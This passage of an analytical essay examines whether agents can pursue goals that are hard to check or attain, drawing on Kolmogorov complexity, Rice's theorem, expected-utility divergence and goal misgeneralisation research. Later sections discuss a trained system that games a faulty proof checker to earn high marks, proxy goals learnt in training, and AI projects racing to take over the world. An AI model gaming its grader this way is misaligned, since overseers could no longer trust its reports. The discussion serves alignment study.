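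Suppose an agent wants a string of *n* bits that no program can compress by more than *c* bits, so that K(x) is at least *n* − *c*. One can find out how common such strings are by counting the programs that are too short. There is one program at most with no bits, two with one bit, four with two bits, and so on, so the number of programs shorter than *n* − *c* bits is at most

$$1 + 2 + 4 + \dots + 2^{\,n-c-1} = 2^{\,n-c} - 1$$

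There are fewer than 2^(*n* − *c*) programs shorter than *n* − *c* bits, and each prints at most one string. Since there are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, fewer than 1 in 2^*c* of them can have a program that short. With *c* = 20, this is less than one in a million. If the agent tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes down the results, the string will almost certainly have a complexity of at least 980.

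But no algorithm can compute the complexity of every string, and the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that proofs don't help much either. For any mechanically checkable set of axioms that proves only true statements, there is a number L such that the axioms can't prove that any particular string has complexity greater than L. Imagine a program that searches all possible proofs for one that some string has complexity greater than L, then prints that string. The program has to contain the axioms and L, but writing down L takes only about log₂ L bits, so if L is large enough, the whole program is shorter than L bits. If it found such a proof, it would print a string that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, because the axioms prove only true statements, so no such proof exists.

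L depends on the axioms and the programming language, and it might be several thousand. In that case, Chaitin's theorem would not rule out a proof for a 1,000-bit string. The agent could toss the coin a million times instead. The chance of failure at *c* = 20 would still be less than one in a million, and nearly every string it could get would have a complexity far above L.

So the agent can almost certainly get what it wants without ever proving that it has. It doesn't need the proof, because even before it looks at the string, it can have a credence of more than 0.999999 that it has succeeded. It would lower that credence only if it noticed a pattern. If it had failed, anyone could show this by producing a short program that prints the string.

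Intelligence alone doesn't help an agent produce a string with complexity close to its length, but flipping a coin does. An agent that runs a billion-bit program and receives nothing from outside cannot produce a ten-billion-bit string with complexity near ten billion, however intelligent it is. Its own program, plus a short note saying which output to print, would be a much shorter program for that string.

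Korten (2021), in *The Hardest Explicit Construction*, examines a related finite problem called *range avoidance*. Given a circuit that turns every string of *n* bits into a string of *n* + 1 bits, the task is to find a string of *n* + 1 bits outside the circuit's range, which is the set of strings it can produce. A circuit with three input bits has 8 inputs but 16 possible outputs, so it must miss at least 8 of them. For any *n*, a string chosen by coin tosses lies outside the range with a probability of at least 1/2. Korten shows that finding a string that no shorter program prints within a set time can be treated as a case of this problem.

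If a string lies in the range, anyone can prove it by naming an input that produces it. Proving that a string lies outside the range may require ruling out all 2^*n* inputs. *Algorithmic Approaches to Lower Bounds* (Tell, 2025) therefore places the question of whether a string lies outside the range in coNP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which the answer "no" always has a short proof. The agent wants to prove the answer "yes", which may have no short proof.

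Ren, Wang and Zhong (2025), in *Hardness of Range Avoidance and Proof Complexity Generators from Demi-Bits*, assume that certain generators of random-looking strings are secure even against attackers who can make lucky guesses. They show that, if this is true, then for any given proof system there are circuits for which no string outside the range has a short proof that it is outside. A string chosen by tossing coins would still be outside the range at least half the time. They also show that, under the same assumption, no efficient method that works without randomness can solve the problem for every circuit. The assumption is unproved, though they consider it natural, and earlier researchers reached similar conclusions from stronger assumptions.

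Some goals are harder to attain when the agent cannot check whether it has succeeded. If the agent could recognise a string outside the range, it could generate up to 20 strings by tossing coins, stop at the first success, and fail less than once in a million attempts. Without a check, it can still produce 20 strings but cannot tell which one to keep, so its chance of success may stay close to 1/2. A check matters less when successes are common. If the circuit's outputs were 20 bits longer than its inputs instead of one bit longer, a single random string would succeed with a probability of at least 1 − 2^(−20). For the hash, the agent has a perfect check, but successes are too rare for it to find one.

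### Making a program and recognising one

The alignment researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that many people think checking is easier than attaining because they have looked at a biased sample of problems. They have in mind problems in NP, roughly those whose solutions are easy to check, so checking is naturally the easier task. His counterexample is producing a program that stops. Writing one is trivial, but no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program stops.

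Commenters objected that anyone who wants a program that stops will write one that obviously does. A program without loops or recursive calls can't run forever. One commenter compared this to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Measuring a pile of 6.0000001 inches would take very precise instruments and some thought about what "tall" means, but a person can avoid this problem by making a twelve-inch pile. Similarly, someone who commissions a program can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Wentworth replied that the danger comes from adversaries, who will look for a case that fools the person doing the checking.

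The reply matters more for delegating work to an untrusted AI than for whether an agent can pursue a goal by itself, because an agent working alone chooses which program to write and has no reason to fool itself. The agent can also confirm that a program stops by running it until it does, so every success in this example has a proof, though sometimes a very long one. Random strings are therefore a better counterexample. The agent cannot prove that any string's complexity exceeds Chaitin's bound, so it cannot switch to a string for which it has such a proof.

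Another commenter suggested the goal of producing a number with exactly two prime factors. An agent can do this by multiplying two large primes, but a stranger who sees only the product may have to factor it to find out whether it qualifies. The agent that made the number can keep the two primes as a record. How hard an outcome is to check therefore depends on what the checker knows about its origin. A record of the coin tosses would not prove that a string is incompressible, since the record is just another copy of the string. But knowing that the string came from a fair coin justifies the agent's high credence that it is incompressible.

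### Rice's theorem and building a program with a property

In 1953, the logician Henry Gordon Rice proved what is now called Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever prints the letter X. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it has the property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) contrasts these properties with properties of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, which are easy to decide.

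The proof uses Turing's result. Suppose some program F has a property that programs without any output lack. For any program M and input *i*, we can write a new program that first runs M on *i* and then, if M stops, does whatever F does. The new program has the property if M stops, because it then behaves exactly like F, and lacks it if M runs forever, because it then never produces any output. An algorithm that could check every program for the property would therefore also determine whether any given M stops on *i*, which Turing ruled out. If programs without output have the property instead, the same proof works with an F that lacks it.

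The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer about every program, but it leaves open how much anyone can know about a particular program. It does not imply that nobody can build a program with the property, such as a safe AI, although people sometimes infer this. In fact, the theorem applies only if at least one program has the property. If none did, always answering "no" would be correct for every program.

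*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the theorem, that engineers should build AI systems to have the property from the start. It proposes starting with a finite set of components that provably have the property and ways of combining them that provably preserve it. Engineers could then build an unlimited number of systems with the property without having to check an arbitrary system.

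They also describe a filter that works for any model guaranteed to stop. A judge function takes the model's input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. If it isn't, the system replaces it with a dummy output that is. For a model that should output a probability, for instance, the filter could clip its output to between 0 and 1. The filtered system's output then passes the judge function on every input, even if nobody knows how the model works.

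This method has several limits, most of which Melo and colleagues acknowledge. They consider writing the judge function the main practical difficulty. For a goal such as producing a string of high complexity, no accurate judge function can exist, so the filter cannot be used, even though repeated coin flips would very probably produce such a string. The dummy outputs may also make the system much less useful. A system that always returns a harmless default would pass a safety judge function without achieving anything else.

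Making a question decidable may not make it practical to answer. If a model always stops, one could in principle test it on every possible input, but there are more 300-bit inputs than atoms in the observable universe. Even if each run of the model stops, a program that runs it in a loop may never end, and programmers use such loops to turn language models into agents. The judge has also approved only single outputs, not everything the agent does with them.

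Melo and colleagues suggest restoring the guarantee with either a cap on the number of steps or a utility function whose time penalty eventually outweighs every possible reward. The cap forces the agent to stop, whereas the penalty only gives it a reason to stop, which helps only if the agent already has the goal its designers intended. Even a system that certainly stops may be badly misaligned, because the same filter with a different judge would guarantee bad behaviour.

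Gumbau Mezquita objects that their approach establishes safety only for one fixed system, whereas an advanced AI would keep rewriting itself. The paper extends Rice's theorem to this case and concludes that no algorithm can determine, for every self-modifying system, whether it will still be safe after its next modification. But this is again a result about checking arbitrary systems. Designers could allow only modifications that come with a proof that they preserve safety, although this would exclude many harmless ones. Gumbau Mezquita thinks such restrictions make the system less general. They probably do, but the theorem doesn't show how much useful ability the system would lose.

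Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that one cannot in general use Rice's theorem to prove it impossible to decide whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being moral or contained, so deciding this might be possible. Even if Fox is wrong, the theorem would restrict only the checking of arbitrary machines.

### Grading goals by complexity class

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI agents by the complexity of the goals they can pursue. At the lowest level above having no goal, an agent pursues a single goal fairly directly. Agents at higher levels take longer sequences of actions, divide goals into subgoals, and balance many subgoals against each other. At the top level, an agent can also invent new goals without limit and interpret vague instructions.

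In footnotes, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect these levels with classes of computational problems. The simplest goals typically correspond to P, the problems an efficient method can solve. Goals with subgoals often correspond to NP, and the abilities at the top level correspond to problems beyond the usual classes, such as undecidable ones.

These comparisons make it unclear whether the scale measures how hard a goal is to check or how hard it is to attain. It seems to measure attaining, since the descriptions of the levels are mostly about planning and the paper suggests the length of a plan as a rough measure. But a problem belongs to NP because its solutions are easy to check, and NP also includes every problem in P. A goal's correspondence to NP therefore doesn't show that it is hard to attain. That would require showing that it is NP-hard, as Håstad did for MAX-3SAT.

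The examples don't follow the complexity classes either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put the Go-playing program AlphaGo two levels below a self-driving car, because winning at Go is a single goal, while the car has to balance safety, speed and comfort as it plans a route. Yet working out which player can force a win on arbitrarily large Go boards is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The scale therefore measures how elaborate an agent's plans can be, which is related to attaining a goal but differs from computational difficulty.

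Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also expect that as goals become more complex, human overseers will find it harder to verify that an agent is aligned, a task that can involve long plans and trade-offs between values. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the complexity classes. An overseer can instantly check whether a file has a given SHA-512 hash, even though no known agent could find such a file.

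Undecidable problems fit the scale least well. No algorithm can solve such a problem for all inputs, so no computer could reach the top level if that level required doing so. The level makes more sense as a description of goals an agent can take on. That reading presupposes that agents can hold such goals, but a classification of agents gives no independent reason to believe that they can.

### Where the arguments switch difficulties

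Some arguments that an intractable goal G cannot be a goal at all depend on the same confusion between checking and attaining. One can set them out like this:

1. No agent can reliably find outcomes that satisfy G.
2. Therefore no agent can evaluate G.
3. An agent that cannot evaluate G has nothing by which to rank outcomes.
4. Therefore no agent can hold G.

The inference from step 1 to step 2 is mistaken. Step 3 is plausible only if "evaluate" means something like "check", since an agent that can check outcomes can rank them. But step 1 is only about attaining outcomes. If the goal is a file with a hash of 512 zeros, step 1 is true as far as anyone knows, but step 2 is false because checking a file takes one computation.

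The argument from tractable cognition switches between the utility function and the behaviour function by calling both "the function that the goal defines". A mind that holds a goal might well need to compute the goal's utility function, but the results that make the argument look strong are mostly about the behaviour function. The pizza customer, for example, could compute the utility function but not the behaviour function.

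An agent can have a way to pursue an outcome even if nobody can check whether it has been attained. For example, if an agent wants an incompressible string, tossing a coin is clearly a better plan than writing a million zeros. Lenman's requirement that a standard must guide action does not exclude this goal, since the agent has excellent guidance and lacks only a way to confirm the result.

Switching between checking and attaining does no harm for the digits of Ω, because both are hopeless. One could therefore propose that an agent can hold a goal only if it can either check or attain that goal. This rule would allow the hash and the random string but exclude the digits. It would need its own argument, because an agent seeking the digits can estimate how likely a string is to be correct even if it can neither check the string nor attain the goal. The rule would also probably exclude more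 than its defenders want. A driver with a hard enough list of addresses can neither find the shortest trip nor confirm that a proposed trip is the shortest. Under the rule, he could want the shortest trip through five addresses but not through a sufficiently difficult list of five thousand.

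## When uncertain beliefs give an agent nothing to act on

The agent with the archive could choose a design because its credences made one design a better bet than the other. But an agent can have sensible credences that don't favour any action. What it can hope to achieve by acting on its credences is its *attainable gain*, the expected utility of the best policy it can find minus that of its default behaviour:

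$$G = EU(\pi_{\text{found}}) - EU(\pi_{\text{default}})$$

If the agent would have used the vault by default, for a value of 6, its attainable gain from choosing the cipher is 8 − 6 = 2. The formula refers to the best policy the agent can *find*, which may be much worse than the best policy that exists. For example, if a thief has one try at a safe with a six-digit combination, the best policy is to dial the right number. But he doesn't know the number, so his expected gain is only a millionth of what the safe contains.

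### Goals that favour no action

An agent may find no policy better than doing nothing in particular. An example is Arbital's goal of making the SHA-512 hash of the universe's quantum state zero as often as possible. Suppose a device records the state and hashes it a fixed number of times, N. There are 2^512 possible hashes, and the agent has no reason to expect one more than another. For each record, its credence that the hash will be zero is therefore about 2^(−512), or 7 × 10^(−155). To do better, it would have to predict the record exactly, because changing a single bit scrambles the hash. The record also covers the agent's own memory, so the agent would have to predict its own calculations too. For every policy it can assess,

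$$EU(\pi) = N \times 2^{-512}$$

and its attainable gain is nil.

Giving the agent credit for near misses would not help, because a random hash begins with one zero on average and the agent can't change that average. An agent that wants a *file* with a certain hash can test a trillion files and keep the best one, but an agent that cares about the hash of the universe has only one universe and can't test the alternatives first. Freezing the universe in a single state would make all N hashes the same, which would give the agent a tiny chance of complete success but would not change the expected number of zeros.

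Many of the policies open to the agent would work, but it can't tell which. If its plan for the next minute consists of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, it has 2^1000 plans to choose from, and about 2^488 of them should make the next hash zero. By contrast, no plan can make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, so knowing more would not help anyone achieve that.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes the most widely held theory of desire, which suggests that an agent indifferent among all its actions does not have the goal. On this theory, Nora wants tea because she is disposed to get herself some, and her pleasant thoughts about tea are not essential to wanting it. An agent that is not disposed to do anything about the hash would then not want it to be zero.

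The other main view supports the opposite answer. It treats desires as positive evaluations rather than as states that move someone to act (Lauria and Deonna, 2017, *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*). A patient waiting for a medical test result can't change it, but she still wants it to be negative. Similarly, the agent can rate a universe with more zero hashes above one with fewer.

The two views can agree about the hash, because something can have a disposition it never shows, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody drops it. The agent would pull a lever if it came to believe that this would make the next hash zero, so it is disposed to act. This is harder to say about the apples, since nobody can describe what such a lever would do. The positive-evaluation view has trouble with the apples too, because there is no possible outcome for the agent to rate highly. If a goal has to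 rank outcomes for an agent, one that gives every possible outcome the same score doesn't qualify. The sceptics therefore have a good case that no intelligent agent can have the goal about the apples. But that case depends on the goal being contradictory, so it doesn't extend to the hash goal, which is only difficult.

The agent may also have a reason to act because it might find a method later. Suppose it has a credence of 10^(−30) that a long programme of research would eventually let it make half of the remaining hashes zero. Per hash, this chance is worth more than 10^120 times as much as relying on luck. The agent should therefore study physics and cryptography, acquire computing power and keep itself running. It would use its discoveries to produce zero hashes, so an equal chance of discovering how to *prevent* them doesn't cancel out this reason to act.

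An agent with this goal could therefore behave much like an ambitious agent with an easier goal. It has nothing to act on only if it gives no credence to ever finding a method, or thinks nothing it does now would make finding one more likely. That is a much stronger condition than having no method now.

### Expected utilities that never settle

An agent can't compare the expected utilities of its actions if they have no definite values. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and an action produces 2^*n* paperclips if this takes *n* tosses. The probabilities halve as the numbers of paperclips double, so

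$$EU = \tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 4 + \tfrac{1}{8}\times 8 + \dots = 1 + 1 + 1 + \dots$$

The sum grows without limit. Another action that produces three times as many paperclips in every case also has infinite expected utility, so the agent can't use expected utility to prefer it. If odd numbers of tosses destroy paperclips instead, the series becomes −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − …. Its running total alternates between −1 and 0, so the action has no expected utility.

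For some idealised agents, every action is like this gamble, even though nobody will offer it. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) describes an agent that gives a number to an unknown environment and receives another number, which determines its utility. The agent assigns some probability to every computable rule that fits what it has seen. It may favour simple rules, provided that an algorithm can calculate a positive minimum for each rule's probability. The paper proves that if the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities are well defined only if the function is bounded, meaning that utility always stays between two fixed limits.

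The proof works because short programs can print enormous numbers. In an ordered list of all programs, the largest number printed by any of the first *x* programs exceeds any given computable function of *x* for infinitely many values of *x*. But the probabilities of the corresponding rules shrink no faster than some computable function. For infinitely many rules, the utility at stake is therefore so large that utility times probability has an absolute value of at least 1. A series with infinitely many such terms cannot converge.

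Gathering evidence doesn't solve this problem. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and whose utility depends on everything it will ever perceive. Whatever the agent has seen, some hypotheses fit all of it and predict enormous utility later. If its utilities are unbounded only from above, in a way an algorithm can exploit, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. If they are also unbounded from below in that way, it is always undefined.

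This is a serious problem for the reply based on expected utility, because that reply assumes an agent can compare expected utilities. But some tractable goals also have this problem, and some intractable goals don't. A paperclip maximiser that values every extra paperclip equally has unbounded utilities. Even if physics limits how many paperclips it can make, it may give some credence to a different physics with no such limit. An agent that gets a utility of 1 for the first 1,000 digits of Ω and 0 otherwise avoids the problem because its utilities are bounded.

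De Blanc gives an uncomputable utility function that is unbounded but has finite expected utilities. It scores a sequence of perceptions by its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose the *i*th program on the agent's list has a probability of about 2^(−*i*). The complexity of what it produces grows only about as fast as the number of digits in *i*, so the terms of the expected-utility sum shrink quickly enough to keep the total finite. If the probabilities fell more slowly, the total could be infinite.

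De Blanc suggests the simplest solution may be a bounded utility function. If no outcome of the coin game can be worth more than 1,000, its expected utility is about 11. Raising the limit to a million increases this only to about 21. A bounded utility function can still count every extra paperclip as an improvement, for example by giving *n* paperclips a score of *n*/(*n* + 1). But this is a different goal, because the agent chooses differently between gambles. It prefers ten paperclips for certain, worth about 0.91, to a coin toss between nothing and a million, worth about 0.5. An agent that values every paperclip equally would choose the coin toss.

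Another possibility is to allow fewer hypotheses. De Blanc also considers giving up the assumption that utility depends only on perceptions, which he thinks may be the most questionable one. He compares it to assuming that people care about how they perceive their friends and not about the friends themselves. Without this assumption, the result would not apply directly, although he suspects that the argument could extend to some other utility functions.

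An agent could also use a different decision rule:

- It could average the *difference* between two actions. If one action always yields one paperclip more than the other, the average difference is 1 even though both totals are infinite. This doesn't help if the differences also grow too fast.
- It could ignore very unlikely outcomes. Ignoring everything less likely than one in a million leaves 19 terms of the coin game, worth 19 in total. But one can divide any outcome into many unlikely ones by describing it in more detail, so what the agent ignores depends on its descriptions.
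- It could assume the worst wherever its hypotheses make no prediction, as Wyeth and Hutter propose. Their rule always gives finite values for bounded utilities, but it can still give infinite ones for unbounded utilities. They also point out that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism.

None of these rules works for every goal, so the sceptics are right that expected utility gives no answer for some combinations of goals and beliefs. The cause is how fast the utilities grow compared with how fast the probabilities shrink.

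### When estimating is as hard as calculating

Even if an expected utility has a definite value, the agent may be unable to estimate it. Programmers often represent uncertain beliefs as a Bayesian network, which specifies how likely each event is given the events that directly influence it. A doctor's network might link smoking to lung disease and lung disease to coughing. The agent uses the network to work out how likely an event is given what it has observed.

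Gregory Cooper showed that calculating these probabilities exactly in a Bayesian network is NP-hard. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed that estimating them is also NP-hard, whether the estimate must be within a fixed margin of the true probability or within a fixed factor of it (summarised in Huggins 2013, *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*).

The caterer who decides yes or no about each dish shows why even a rough estimate can be so hard. Suppose he tosses a coin for each of 100 dishes, and an alarm goes off if the resulting menu satisfies every guest or if the alarm develops a fault, which has a probability of 2^(−200). When the alarm goes off, he has to estimate how likely it is that every guest is satisfied.

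If no menu satisfies everyone, the answer is 0. If at least one does, the coins had at least a 2^(−100) chance of choosing it, which is 2^100 times the chance of a fault, so the answer is almost exactly 1. Anyone who can estimate the probability to within 0.4 can therefore tell whether a suitable menu exists, and no known method can do that quickly for every guest list. The caterer could simulate the coin tosses, but if only one menu works, he should expect to run about 2^100 simulations before the alarm goes off.

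The same difficulty arises when an agent looks for a good explanation of what it has seen. In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij discuss finding the most probable explanation of some observations. It is NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the highest possible, or even one whose probability reaches a fixed minimum such as 0.1. They accept that approximate methods often run fast and work well, but only on inputs for which the problem is easy. For example, the problem is tractable if the Bayesian network's connections are close enough to a tree.

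Choosing a policy can be equally hard, even if success is easy to recognise. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study a standard model of an agent that sees only part of the state of its world. They assume that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Under this assumption, they show that no fast method can guarantee even 1 per cent of the best possible reward in every case, or always find a policy at least as good as the average one.

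One can adapt their proof to the caterer. Suppose a machine goes through the guest list and asks an agent whether to serve each dish a guest has mentioned. The agent sees the dish's name but not the guest's, and it has no memory, so it must always give the same answer about the same dish. It gets a reward of 1 if every guest is satisfied and 0 otherwise. If only one of the 2^100 possible menus works, the average reward across policies is 2^(−100), and only the policy that produces the right menu does at least that well. If the agent can remember everything it has seen, estimating how much reward it could get is probably even harder. For some kinds of policy in processes that go on forever, no algorithm can always find one that is close to the best.

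These results are about guarantees that cover every case. Lusena and colleagues point out that existing methods are fast and nearly optimal in many cases. An agent with limited computing power can use this in several ways.

If the agent can simulate a policy and score the results, it can estimate the policy's expected utility by averaging the scores. With scores between 0 and 1, about 18,500 independent simulations are enough to get within 0.01 of the true value 95 per cent of the time, however complicated the policy is. This doesn't work for the alarm because the agent would almost never simulate the event it needs to know about.

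An agent can also try a method that is fast only for some problems. *Polynomial-Time Relational Probabilistic Inference in Open Universes* (2025) describes a method of probabilistic inference that is guaranteed to be fast for clearly defined classes of problems.

The user doesn't know in advance whether a particular problem belongs to one of them. The agent can give the method a fixed amount of time and use a rougher estimate if the method doesn't finish.

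An agent can also prefer plans whose effects it can predict, as engineers choose bridge designs they know how to analyse. It doesn't need a policy that is close to the best, or even above average, because it gains by doing better than its default. For example, a caterer who would otherwise serve last year's menu can add the chocolate cake that twelve guests have asked for.

The sceptics' point is stronger for mathematical questions. Huggins explains that Dagum and Luby found an efficient randomised method for networks without extreme probabilities, and that the difficulty arises when some events almost completely determine others. In mathematics, the axioms and definitions completely determine each digit of π. Researchers have designed agents that reason about such questions and about their own future versions, but according to Arbital, the computing time of the latest designs in early 2017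 was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements they considered. With doubly exponential growth, making a statement slightly longer can square the computing time.

If all these methods fail, the agent may have the same estimate for every action. Its attainable gain is then zero, even though an agent with more computing power would see large differences between the actions. But this can also happen with a goal as simple as earning the caterer's reward, which the agent only has to read.

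### Beliefs that evidence leaves open

The standard for logical induction does not determine where an agent's credence in an independent statement settles. Suppose two agents have to bet for or against an independent statement X, and both value winning at 1. If one agent's credence settles at 0.7 and the other's at 0.3, they will keep betting on opposite sides, even though they want the same thing and have proved the same theorems.

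Their bets alone don't reveal these credences, because an observer could attribute different ones to them and adjust their utilities to match.

Some critics of the orthogonality thesis conclude that an agent doesn't divide cleanly into beliefs, which improve as it becomes more intelligent, and values, which can stay the same. The credence in X is neither a fixed value, since it changes as the agent notices how X is related to other statements, nor an ordinary belief, since equally intelligent agents can end up with different credences. The agent can't set such credences aside, because it often can't tell which statements are independent. If these credences affect how it judges outcomes, its judgements will change as it thinks more, so its intelligence can't increase while its values stay exactly the same. These critics don't expect all intelligent agents to end up with the same values, since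 reasoning doesn't settle all of these credences.

One reply is that Arbital's version of the thesis covers this case, because it allows for any difficulty inherent in a goal. If the best action depends on X and nobody can settle X, that difficulty is part of the goal. Someone the aliens paid to pursue the goal would face the same open question. This shows that wanting the goal for its own sake adds no further difficulty, but it doesn't show that beliefs and values can be separated.

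Another reply is that an agent can have evidence about a statement without a proof. Most computer scientists believe that some problems can't be solved efficiently even though their solutions are easy to check. They would probably keep believing this if someone proved that the usual axioms can't settle it, because decades of searching have produced no efficient method. A cautious cipher designer might still prepare for the possibility that one exists.

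The strength of the critics' argument depends on what X is. If X is the claim that a certain program never stops, then X is either true or false. An agent that changes its credence in X is then revising its estimate of how well an outcome satisfies the same goal, as the art collector does when she doubts a painting. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is a harder case. The usual axioms neither prove nor refute it, and some philosophers doubt that it is either true or false. If a goal depended on it, there might be no fact for the agent's credence to be right about, and the credence would then be hard to distinguish from a preference.

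An agent with a credence of 0.7 in X would still have something to act on. Betting on X is worth 0.7 and choosing a side by coin toss is worth 0.5, so the agent can gain 0.2 by betting on X instead of tossing a coin. The gain would be zero only if the credence were exactly 0.5.

### Attainable gain and checking

Suppose an agent wants paperclips and also wants the hash of the universe to be zero, and sees no prospect of ever influencing the hash. The hash adds the same amount to the expected utility of every policy, so the agent chooses exactly as it would if it wanted only paperclips.

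If the agent wants an incompressible string instead of the hash, it will spend a moment tossing coins to produce one, even though it may never be able to confirm that the string is incompressible. It can immediately check whether a file's hash is zero, but if it wants such a file, its chance of finding one is so small that it will use its computers to make paperclips instead unless it values the file enormously.

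Whether a goal shapes an agent's behaviour therefore depends on how much the agent can gain by pursuing it, not on how easily it can check the outcome. Checking matters when it increases that gain, for instance by letting the agent make many attempts and keep the best. How large the gain must be depends on what else the agent wants.

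## Whether training can instil a goal that nobody can check

An agent may have good reason to act on a goal that nobody can check, but the goal has to come from somewhere. Developers train a large neural network by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely, rather than writing a utility function into it. Someone who doubts that a superintelligence could have an uncheckable final goal can therefore fall back on the weaker claim that such an agent could exist, but that training may never produce one because training works through evaluation.

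### Christiano's concern

According to Arbital, Christiano sees a significant chance that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful agent with limited resources, though he doesn't think this is the most likely outcome. Such an agent would keep retraining parts of itself and would need a way to score them. An agent whose goal is to keep a number on a screen high can get the score directly from its sensors, but one whose goal is for people to flourish can sense only signs of flourishing, and its retrained parts may come to pursue those signs instead. The goals that don't last could include the ones that are good for humans, which would make a safe AI harder to build.

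In the comments, Christiano suggests that optimising sensory data may be a core part of some useful algorithms, and that redirecting this optimisation towards anything else may use a constant fraction of the agent's resources. Yudkowsky would count the orthogonality thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could think with about 95 per cent of the efficiency of any other agent with the same resources. Christiano wants the gap to vanish as agents become more sophisticated, but he doesn't think a small gap would matter much. In his toy model, two projects race to take over the world, and their productivity typically varies by a factor of two. A project with a 5 per cent handicap still wins about 48 per cent of the time. The handicap matters more if there are many competitors or the race is long enough for luck to average out.

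Yudkowsky appeals to theoretical agents that can have any utility function, and knows of no reason why efficient versions of them should exist only for certain goals. Christiano offers the beginnings of such a reason, which is that sensors can provide a score for some goals but not others.

However, the designers of these theoretical agents specify the utility function directly, so the designs don't show that training could instil it. Arbital separately lists *value loadability*, the claim that at least one method humans could actually use would let them give an advanced agent any goal they chose. If training can't instil uncheckable goals, value loadability fails for those goals unless another method works, but agents with such goals could still exist.

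Developers could also write the goal in directly, but *Orthogonality is expensive*, a blog post about how current systems learn, explains why they seldom do. An agent whose goal is a separate component has to plan afresh at every step. Training a network to go straight from situations to good actions is much more efficient. The network then learns habits that suit the reward used in training, and it may never learn facts that matter only for other goals.

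### Goals that earn the same scores

A training signal can depend only on what the evaluator can measure. Let o(w) be everything the evaluator observes about an outcome *w*, and let *r* be the rule that turns observations into a score. For any two outcomes,

$$o(w_1) = o(w_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad r(o(w_1)) = r(o(w_2))$$

An outcome that satisfies the goal gets the same score as one that only appears to satisfy it. So if two goals lead to the same observations throughout training, the scores cannot favour either. Which one the system acquires then depends on other things, such as its architecture, what it has already learnt and which goal is easier for it to represent.

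Suppose a developer wants a system to say truthfully whether programs ever stop. To grade its answers, she runs each program for a million steps. If the program stops, the right answer is "yes". If it is still running but she finds a proof that it never stops, the right answer is "no". She discards the rest. The system might acquire the goal she intended, or it might acquire the proxy goal of saying "yes" exactly when a program stops within a million steps.

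| Program | Answer under the true goal | Answer under the proxy | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after 12 steps | Yes | Yes | Uses it |
| Stops after 800,000 steps | Yes | Yes | Uses it |
| Never stops, and she finds a proof | No | No | Uses it |
| Stops after 3 million steps | Yes | No | Discards it |

The two goals differ only on programs that she discards. Running every program for longer wouldn't help, because a proxy with a higher limit would fit the new training set just as well. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *hackable* if it ever scores one policy higher than another that is better by the true standard. The million-step proxy is hackable, but the training set contains no evidence of this.

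The system could also just want high marks. Suppose the developer's proof checker has a fault and accepts a few bad proofs. On those programs, a system that wants high marks and knows about the fault will give the wrong answer and outscore a system that wants to tell the truth. A system that wants to tell the truth can never outscore an equally capable one that wants high marks. This is the best argument that training will not produce an uncheckable goal.

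The same argument applies to the goal of making paperclips. A developer who counts paperclips with a camera is rewarding the system for producing certain images. She can visit the warehouse and penalise a system that has put up a photograph of paperclips, whereas nobody can do a similar check that settles every program. But her visit is only one more measurement, and a system could aim to pass both checks. If training always produced a desire for high marks, it could not produce a paperclip maximiser either.

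### When a few cases separate the goals

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied training that includes some cases where pursuing the true goal and pursuing a proxy lead to different behaviour. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes. In most of the training mazes the cheese was in the top left corner, so a mouse that went to the corner got as much reward as one that looked for cheese. They then tested the mouse in mazes with the cheese elsewhere.

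A few training mazes that separate the two goals may not be enough. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction α of the mazes separate the goals. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If α is 0.01 and training stops once the mouse's average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible, the result can be a mouse that ignores cheese.

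In the experiments, mice given standard training preferred the corner to the cheese until about 10 per cent of the mazes put the two in different places. The threshold was similar in a task with keys and chests. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, separating them in 1 per cent of the mazes was enough to make the mouse look for the cheese instead of the dish.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose letting an adversary choose the training mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible reward. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary picks more mazes with the cheese away from the corner. They prove that a policy trained almost perfectly in this way will be nearly optimal for any mixture of mazes. In practice, the strongest version worked even when only 1 maze in 100,000 distinguished the goals, but it used a program that calculated the best possible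 reward in each maze. A version that estimated that reward from the mouse's past results did worse than standard training in the task with keys and chests.

The method also assumes that the reward is reliable wherever the goals diverge. This holds for the mouse, because a simple program can tell whether the mouse has reached the cheese. But the developer who wants true answers about programs can't mark the answers for the programs on which her two goals diverge.

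### Acquiring an uncheckable goal by generalisation

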